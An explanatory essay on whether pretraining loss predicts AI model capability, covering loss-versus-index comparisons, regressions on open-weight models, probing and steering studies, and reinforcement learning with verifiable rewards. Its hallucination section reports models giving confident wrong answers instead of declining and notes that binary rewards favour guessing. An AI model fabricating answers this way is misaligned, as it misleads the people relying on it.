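Anthropic's losses are also measured on its own code and are much lower, at 0.313 for Claude 1 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. As oaoage explains in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because the losses are measured on different text. According to METR, Anthropic's curve also seems to have steepened in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

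### Equal losses, unequal scores

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's curve in a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Kaplan measured the finished systems with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI calculates the ECI by combining many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A later section discusses whether a single index can represent general ability.

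The table lists Kaplan's examples as 机器之心 and oaoage report them. AECI is Anthropic's version of the index, and the last column gives Epoch AI's own scores for the same models. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is an informal name for the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on the company's own code | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
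| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

GPT-4o and o3 have virtually the same loss, but their AECI scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but their scores span more than ten points. The two indices agree to within about two points on every model, so this pattern does not come from anything peculiar to Anthropic's scoring.

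Other pairs give the same result. If Mowshowitz has read the chart correctly, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, but Epoch AI scores them at 126 and 153. He also places GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 close together, and their scores are 138 and 159. DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it trained DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so their pretraining losses are the same. R1 scores 139.7 and the original V3 scores 133.1.

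In these pairs, o1, o3 and R1 differ from their counterparts in more than training. They also do more computation for each answer because they write long chains of thought. The gaps therefore combine the effects of reinforcement learning and longer output.

The table also contains some support for Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both predate OpenAI's use of reasoning training on its main models, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. If that rate held for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 0.115 lower than GPT-4.5's, it would score 41 points higher than GPT-4.5. The actual gain on AECI is 39 points, from 137 to 176.4.

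This close match leaves none of the gain to be explained by reinforcement learning. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 is not, and moving from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points without any improvement in loss. Adding the two effects gives 63 points, far more than the 39 that need explaining. The match may be luck, since a rate based on two models is very weak evidence for a forecast. The effects may also overlap, or each 0.01 of loss may bring fewer points than it used to. In any of these cases, a given drop in loss does not bring a fixed gain in ability.

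Recent Claude models with lower losses have generally scored higher on ability. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, had a loss of 0.250 and an AECI of 169.9, and an unreleased model from November had 0.225 and 186.3. 机器之心 gives both numbers for seven models in that range, including those two, and the only exception to the pattern is an unreleased model from August, which had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4). But the later models mostly had newer post-training as well as lower losses, so these figures can't be used to separate the effects of the two.

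### What the pairs leave open

Kaplan's pairs are strong evidence that loss does not determine how good the finished system is, but much weaker evidence against Pachocki's claim about where the ability came from. In his view, later methods draw out abilities that pretraining made, and better methods would raise scores at the same loss. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 might come from eliciting what the base model could already do on rare attempts, or from new ability. The loss would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes controlled experiments that compare a base model with its trained version over many attempts.

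A stronger version of the view, that a developer could predict the finished system's abilities from the pretraining loss alone, does seem untenable. Even if all those abilities were latent in the base model, its performance can differ from the finished system's by 22 points.

A high loss can also be misleading. 机器之心 relays Kaplan's argument that developers could make a model's loss look worse with almost no downside. They might change how they shrink the adjustments to the model's weights at the end of pretraining, add training objectives besides predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. None of these changes need hurt the model once reinforcement learning is complete. Customers do not pay for low loss, whereas a company that made its benchmark scores worse would be harming its own product or lying. Ivanov gives the extreme example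 of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its log-perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

These tricks matter mostly for Pachocki's proposed limits. They also show that the measure depends on details of pretraining that have little to do with what the model can later learn to do. Comparisons are safest between models that a company has trained in much the same way.

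### Holding perplexity fixed

Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much of the overall trend is associated with falling loss, which individual examples such as GPT-4.5 and o3 cannot show. He used open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure. He included the reasoning models that had an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. This left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

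He measured the perplexity of each base model on text published after every model's training data ended, so none of them could have memorised it. He also adjusted the figures to remove the effect of different tokenizers. Then he fitted a linear formula,

ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

where a, b and c are the numbers that give the best fit. The number of interest is c, the difference in ECI that goes with a release date one year later when perplexity is the same. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. So if two of these models had equally good base models by this measure and one came out a year after the other, the formula would put the newer one 6.9 points ahead.

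For comparison, Ivanov worked out how fast the best open-weight reasoning models had improved overall, using Epoch AI's method. The answer was 13.3 points a year, somewhat less than the 16.6 he cites from Epoch AI for the whole frontier. (Epoch AI's analysis of data from September 2026 has 14.) Dividing the two rates gives

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 0.52

Scores at a fixed perplexity therefore rose about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Using code, web text or the miscellaneous mixture made little difference to the estimate. Larger changes to the analysis, such as looking only at models from a single company, moved it further, but 52% always stayed within the error bars.

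The regression describes how three quantities vary together in a sample of models. Nobody assigned the models their perplexities or their post-training at random, so the regression does not show that post-training produced 52% of the progress and pretraining the other 48%. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but it could fit just as well if the causes were quite different.

The release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, longer answers and distillation from stronger models. It can also reflect changes in pretraining. As the first section explained, developers now mix instructions and written-out reasoning into the last part of training a base model. This may prepare a model for later training without making it any better at predicting new web pages. The benefit would then count towards the 52%, even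 though the change was made before post-training.

An error in the other direction is just as plausible. Companies that can train a base model with very low perplexity probably have more money and skilled staff, and so also do better post-training. Some of the effect that the formula attributes to perplexity would then come from post-training.

A deeper problem is that the two stages may multiply each other's effects. Suppose ability is the quality of the base model times the quality of its post-training, and both rise from 2 to 3. Ability then rises from 4 to 9, a gain of 5. Improving either one alone would have added only 2. The remaining point appears only when both improve, so no percentage split of the gain between them is correct. Reinforcement learning might well work like this, since the base model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward.

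The percentage also mixes two groups of models. Its numerator comes from all 19 models and its denominator from those that set records, so it is not a share of a single total. Because every model in the sample is a reasoning model, the 6.9 points exclude the one-off gain from introducing reasoning training, such as the step from DeepSeek-V3 to R1. Ivanov is unsure how far the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly if companies had agreed to cap perplexity and put all their effort into other methods.

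Even with these problems, the regression makes it unlikely that perplexity is all that matters for open-weight models, or that it has stopped mattering. The 6.9 should have been close to zero if perplexity were all that mattered, but its interval is well above zero. Scores at a fixed perplexity also seem to have risen more slowly than the frontier, when they should have risen about as fast if perplexity had stopped mattering.

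### Two breaks at different times

The timing of progress is also hard to explain by pretraining loss. Epoch AI drew a line through the ten non-reasoning models that set a new record on the ECI, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it rises by 6 points a year. A second line, through 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14 points a year.

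OpenAI made the models that started this acceleration, but its pretraining loss was flat at the time. When its loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, the ECI and the MCI, METR's own index of abilities, continued on their existing trends.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation on 5 December 2026 in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they propose that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Some models can use them to check their work, find mistakes and try another approach, while others repeat themselves or drift off the task. This skill raises scores on the ECI and MCI, which let models write a great deal before answering, but log-perplexity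 measures only how well a model predicts one token at a time. Pachocki also notes, according to overfeed.news, that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

A rough formula makes the idea easier to follow:

yearly gain in ability = (gain from lower loss) + (gain from better use of tokens)

Suppose that OpenAI's gain was 14 points a year throughout. Before 2026, loss was nearly flat, so almost all of the gain would have come from better use of tokens. After February 2026, loss was falling fast, and its fall might have accounted for, say, 8 of the 14 points. The total could then have stayed at 14 only if the gain from better use of tokens had dropped to about 6.

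The awkward part of the hypothesis is that it requires one source of progress to have slowed down at about the time the other sped up, and by a similar amount. That could have happened if OpenAI moved staff and computing power from reasoning to pretraining, but a direct measurement of how well each model uses its tokens would make the explanation more convincing. The researchers offer this explanation only as a possibility.

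It may also be too early to say that ability did not accelerate, because the last record in Epoch AI's fit came only four months after the break in OpenAI's loss. Anthropic's index, AECI, shows some sign of acceleration. It rose by about 22 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, then by 16.4 points in the five months to Anthropic's unreleased November model, or about 39 a year. This comparison exaggerates the change, because it starts from a public release and ends with a model that is still in-house. The sharpest break in loss was also at a different company.

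### One speed-up for each company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company's ECI trend separately and found that the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI. OpenAI then led the field for a while, so its trend was nearly the same as the overall trend. Anthropic's trend did not change in 2024, but its slope also roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either acceleration, so it was slightly faster after both and caught up.

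Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI coding agents that accelerate the company's research. nostalgebraist doubts this, because nobody explained OpenAI's very similar speed-up that way, and agents in 2024 were not good enough to have caused it. If reasoning had sped up the field once and agents had sped it up again, progress should now be about four times as fast as at first, but each company has doubled its pace only once. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's speed-up came simply from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year later than OpenAI's.

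Anthropic's losses fit this reading reasonably well. Between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or about 0.027 a year. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, it fell from 0.279 to 0.250, or about 0.025 a year. On average, loss fell no faster in the period that includes Anthropic's break than in the earlier one. The data are sparse, and the averages could hide a sudden drop near the end of 2025, but they give no sign that better pretraining caused the break.

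However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025, well before the break. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore has to depend on the scale of the reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has not published how much it used for each model.

Even for 2024, it is hard to tell which change caused the acceleration in capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that, within a few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, spend more computation on each answer and have models write out their reasoning. One of the four measures that Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which the model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight restrictions.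 If so, at least part of the acceleration in 2024 was in models' ability to make use of long answers, many attempts and tools, which a base model's loss would not be expected to reflect.

### Tasks done without written reasoning

If loss reflects what a model can do when predicting a single token, it should be a better guide to tasks in which the model has to answer immediately. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's researchers did find that models can complete a wider range of tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls, and Kaplan accepts the finding.

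The result answers an objection to using loss as a measure of ability, which is that a model might lower its loss merely by learning more about formatting and favourite variable names, as in the example of the 1,000-token file. That alone would give no reason to expect improvement on problems that require several steps of thinking. Models do get better at these problems, so at least some of the improvement in prediction goes together with being able to work more out internally before producing a token. This is good evidence that pretraining has been making base models more capable, including during 2026, when the ECI showed no change of pace.

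Pretraining loss is evidence about the base model only. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and many tasks do not fit within that limit however good the model is. With a low enough loss, a model might notice a wrong comparison sign in a function as soon as it sees the code. But it would still have to take many steps, and keep them directed at the goal, to find that function among 3,000 files, run the tests and respond to an unexpected failure.

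## From stored knowledge to usable skill

A model can have a very low loss on a text and still fail to answer simple questions about it. This makes it harder to say where abilities come from, because if a base model stores a fact but can't use it, the later training that makes the fact usable could count either as elicitation or as a new ability. The clearest demonstration uses biographies of fictional people.

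### Invented biographies

A model trained on the internet may correctly answer where Abraham Lincoln was born because its training data included a biography of him, or because the data included that exact question from a quiz site. To rule out the second explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch only on biographies of 100,000 invented people. A program gave each person a unique name and a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer determined the sixth fact, the city where the person worked. The program then wrote one sentence for each fact, choosing from about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

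Next, the researchers fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. This training included many questions and showed the right form of answer. The model had also been trained on the biographies of everyone in the test group, but not on any questions about those people.

In the simplest version, each person had one biography and the facts always came in the same order. The models memorised these texts, predicting the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and more than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which came straight after the name. A larger model that saw each person 1,350 times did no better, whatever fine-tuning settings the researchers tried. Varying the pretraining text made a very large difference:

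| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order of facts | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover some piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. In the models trained on one biography per person, a probe could hardly ever identify the employer until the word just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

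So the model was using all the preceding sentences as its cue. They were enough to identify the person, since 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities make over 13 million combinations for only 100,000 people. The model never had to connect the employer with the name, and a question that gives only the name doesn't include the sentences it relied on. When the wording and order of the sentences varied, the name was the only reliable cue, and a probe could recover all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

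The benefit also spread to people whose own biographies had not changed. When the researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities, accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. Web text describes many people in many different wordings, so models trained on it should usually store facts in a form they can use to answer questions.

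These results support the view that pretraining matters most, but they also show that pretraining has to do more than store the facts. The same fine-tuning worked only if pretraining had linked the facts to the names. However, the models were tiny by current standards and had to answer immediately. A model that first recited Anya's biography would probably recall her employer, because the earlier details would cue it.

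### Facts that never come out

Full-sized models have a similar problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the best ones had stored most of the facts, and that their errors came mostly from failing to recall them. These failures were concentrated on rare facts and on reversed questions, such as asking which book an author wrote when the training text named the book first. Both patterns fit the biography experiments, because a rare fact has appeared in few wordings and a reversed question gives the model a different cue.

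In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters contain that does not appear in their answers. They used about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as who wrote a given book or which company makes a given vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. Another language model marked each answer as right or wrong.

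Their measure of knowledge looks at every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs)

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to the answer, or to the word "True" when it is asked whether the answer is right. It can also come from a probe trained on the model's activations for other questions. A model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher with the probe than with any score based on the model's output.

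For example, they asked Google's Gemma 2 which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The candidates included two correct answers and four incorrect ones, and pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked three of the pairs correctly, so K was 0.375, while the probe ranked all eight correctly. Across the study, K averaged 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama.

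On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet on 9% of all the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Some of these cases must be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain most of them. The probe succeeded on about a sixth of the questions with no correct sample. Random ranking would do as well if each question had five different wrong answers, but a model that is wrong 1,000 times probably gives many more than five.

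Models still recognise answers more easily than they produce them. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe pick from the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but it would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. Even 1,000 attempts can miss a fact that a probe can pick out, so repeated sampling is an imperfect test of what a model knows.

Letting the model write before it answers is another way to reach such facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning brought out correct answers that models practically never reached without it, even over many attempts. Part of the gain came from the extra computation that additional tokens allow. The rest came mostly from writing down related facts, which made the answer easier to retrieve. Breaking a question into steps explained little of the gain. If the model wrote down false facts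 along the way, its final answer was less likely to be right.

### A thousand examples

If a model has already learned what it knows in pretraining, post-training might only have to teach it how to present that knowledge. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, meaning post-training, teaches it which formats to use with people.

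They tested the idea by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on just 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Human judges then compared the model's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated the model's responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The fine-tuned model could also hold a conversation, although none of the 1,000 examples was a dialogue, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at this. Thirty examples are very few to teach conversation from nothing, so the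 model presumably had most of the skill already.

The weakness of this test is that people's preferences depend heavily on style, which is what the hypothesis says fine-tuning teaches. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) looked instead at whether models got mathematics and multi-step questions right. Style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would have expected. But reasoning continued to improve, and performance followed a power law in the number of examples D:

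performance ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. The hypothesis therefore holds up well for format and poorly for reasoning. A process that needs ever more examples is hard to call superficial, even if the extra examples only elicit an existing ability more reliably.

The study also found that post-training can help a model absorb facts from after its pretraining data ends. Other research suggests that adding facts this way is riskier than adding them during pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises several studies in which fine-tuning changed how confidently a model responds, but not where it stores facts. Forcing new facts in at this stage made models more likely to invent things.

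Newer evidence also supports the hypothesis. A post-trained model usually has far fewer plausible ways to continue a text than a base model does. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", supplied by a small post-trained model made the output of a 70-billion-parameter base model about as predictable as a post-trained model's. This explains how post-training can change a model's manner with so little training, though more predictable answers are not necessarily more accurate.

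Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that showing what superficial methods can achieve does not measure how much of post-training is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed definition here, and that supporters have used three kinds of evidence: that adapting a model takes few examples, few changed parameters, or only a good prompt. These need not go together, since a training run could change very few parameters and still need a million examples to find the right values. The paper proposes a stricter definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs a task.

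### Errors planted in arithmetic

It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it reasons better or makes better use of the reasoning it already had. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) therefore looked for changes inside a model during RLVR. They used 13 copies of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, saved from step 200 to step 2,600 of the training. Over this period, the share of GSM8K problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

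The researchers took solutions the model had got right and planted a mistake in an early step. They added 3 to a number, swapped one operation for another, or changed the size of a result. The model then wrote the rest of the solution, and the researchers used probes to test whether a planted mistake could be detected from the model's activations.

AUROC measures a probe's success as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen flawed solution above a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In the main test, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 copies, a range no larger than the statistical uncertainty. The model got better at the problems, but its internal signs of a mistake did not become clearer.

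A flat result could also mean that the method cannot detect change. To check this, Bangera and Gupta trained probes to tell early copies of the model from late ones. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the token that gives the final answer but were close to chance at the reasoning steps. That is good evidence that this stretch of training mostly affected the choice of answer.

The study's title is much broader than its result, however. The earliest copy had already been through pretraining, instruction training and 200 steps of RLVR, so the experiment could not detect earlier changes. The improvement to be explained was also only 3.3 points. In a follow-up with more data, the probe reached 0.983 at its best layer, which left almost no room for the signal to become clearer.

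A probe also shows only that information is present in the network, not whether the model uses it. RLVR could teach a model to go back and correct a step when a sign of a mistake that it already represents appears. The probe's results could be the same before and after this training, even though the model had learned an important skill.

Base models can also learn the signs of a mistake unusually easily in arithmetic, because their pretraining text contains a huge number of sums and a wrong sum is wrong at a particular token. An agent fixing a bug may make the mistake of spending fifty steps searching the wrong part of the project. No single token contains that mistake, and people publish their finished code much more often than a record of how they searched, so RLVR might have to build the internal signs of such a mistake with very little from pretraining to work with. Bangera and Gupta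 limit their claims to one model and one kind of task.

### Steering a base model to reason

Other researchers intervene in the network instead of only reading it. In steering, they add a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations as the model writes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) did this with models distilled from DeepSeek R1. Adding or subtracting the right vector changed how often the models backtracked in their reasoning and how much uncertainty they expressed.

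In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used steering to make base models reason. They studied nine pairs, each a base model and a "thinking" model made from it. They sorted the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that pushed the base model towards the tokens the thinking model would have written.

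In the final test, the base model wrote the solution while the thinking model read along. Where both would have chosen the same next token, the researchers left the base model alone. Where the two disagreed, the thinking model's activations determined which kind of step was due, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model. The score for each pair is the share of the gap that steering closed:

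gap recovered = (steered base − base) / (thinking − base)

Three of the thinking models come from the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the easiest to compare. MATH500, a set of competition problems, is harder than GSM8K.

| Thinking model and its training | Test | Base | Steered base | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
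| Open-Reasoner-Zero, reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill, distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| R1-Distill, distillation | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ, distillation-style fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |
| QwQ, distillation-style fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

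Across all the tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distillation, but their detailed results average about 8% for the four distilled models, and 11% if QwQ is included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also adds new ones from the teacher. Finished models of similar size had similar scores, so the difference in recovery isn't simply because one group was better.

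Control experiments make it unlikely that steering just fed the base model the answers. With the reinforcement-learning pairs, the researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. When they replaced the trained vectors with random ones, the base model did worse than with no steering at all. When they kept the trained vectors but chose at random which to apply, the recovery fell to between 20% and 28%.

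The 76% average combines very different results for small and large models. On MATH500 and a second set of competition problems, steering recovered about 93% of the gap for the two smallest models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about half for the two largest. The larger models also had much bigger gaps to close. If reinforcement learning adds anything new, it is likely to show up in large models on hard problems, where the experiment leaves about half of the improvement unexplained.

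Successful steering shows that the base model's own parameters can carry out the reasoning steps when something else triggers them at the right moments, so reinforcement learning did not build all of these steps from nothing. Steering does not show that the base model could reason this well alone, because the thinking model supplied the timing throughout and its output also shaped the vectors. The timing may be the hardest part. A programmer who can run a test, read an error message and undo a change, but doesn't know when to do each, will not fix many bugs. Learning when to do these things would count as a new ability by any practical test.

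Unsuccessful steering proves even less. As Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, the low figures for distillation could mean that the distilled models learned new ways to reason, or just that the researchers didn't find the right vectors. An ability can also be partly old and partly new. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a vector taken from a base model's activations made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, meaning that it abandoned a line of thought and tried another. The same vector did not make the base model backtrack, so pretraining had formed the internal pattern and later training gave it a new use.

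### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Timing matters for facts too, because a model has to decide whether to answer at all. The company Artificial Analysis tests this with a benchmark of difficult factual questions, which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced. Models answer from memory and are allowed to say that they don't know. The company reports accuracy separately from what it calls the hallucination rate:

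hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the rate measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

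Claude Fable 5.2 shows the same combination. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, or 57% of those it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, gave wrong answers to only 8% of the questions it did not get right. Knowing a great deal is a different skill from holding back when one doesn't know.

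Two older models with equal knowledge differed in how often they made things up. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions for 38.8% of the subjects they were asked about. Llama made things up for 30.0% of the subjects and declined most of the rest, while Gemma made things up for 58.7% and declined under 3%.

Scoring rules may explain some of the guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that most tests give no penalty for a wrong answer, which encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt everything. Suppose a model has a chance p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, guessing earns p on average, which always beats declining. If a wrong answer costs a point, guessing earns

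p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and is worthwhile only when p is above one half. RLVR with a reward of 1 or 0 uses the first rule, so unless developers add a penalty, it will tend to favour guessing.

A model with a high rate may still have a good internal estimate of p and guess anyway. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero even if it had no such estimate. To separate the ability to estimate p from the tendency to decline, one would have to check whether a model declines mainly the questions it would have got wrong. The probes that Gekhman and colleagues trained suggest that models contain more information about which answers are right than their output reflects. Post-training could teach a model to act on that information without adding any facts.

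How much a model should guess also depends on the task. A coding agent can reasonably try a doubtful patch because the project's tests will usually catch a bad one, but someone who asks a chatbot for the date of an event has no such check on the answer.

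## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

The steering experiments in the previous section suggested that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has. If that holds in general, a base model should, with enough attempts, solve every problem its trained version solves. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving both models hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problems. In most of these tests, the trained model does far better on a single attempt but loses much or all of its lead when both models get many attempts. Researchers disagree about what this means.

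### How a reward changes the model

In RLVR, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem and a program checks them. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then works out an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a routine one. If only one of eight attempts in a group is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If seven of the eight are right, each of those seven has an advantage of only 0.38.

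The checker evaluates only the final result. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that this kind of reward is zero at every token except the last, which makes it hard to tell which steps deserve the credit. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a clever idea, a pointless detour and a slip that the model later fixed, all three become more likely. Good steps become more likely over training only because, across many attempts, they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

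When all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore learns least from the problems on which it most needs to improve, because all eight attempts at them usually fail. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) calculates that if a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, all eight will fail 43% of the time. This rises to 92% at a success rate of 1%, and to 98% at 0.2%.

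These problems do not stay as they were, though, because the same parameters serve every problem. Practice on easier problems might teach the model something that helps with the hard ones. It might also make the model settle on a favourite approach, so that a rare correct approach to a hard problem dies out before any group happens to include it. Zhou argues that this second effect comes from seeing too few attempts, and not from the goal of the training. With unlimited attempts, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model, the best possible result of training would turn a success rate w into

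w × e^β / (w × e^β + 1 − w)

where β measures how strongly the reward counts against the penalty. This is larger than w whenever w is above zero and below one, so in theory no solution would be lost.

### The curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current argument with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They took models that other groups had trained with RLVR and used pass@k to compare each one with the model it started from.

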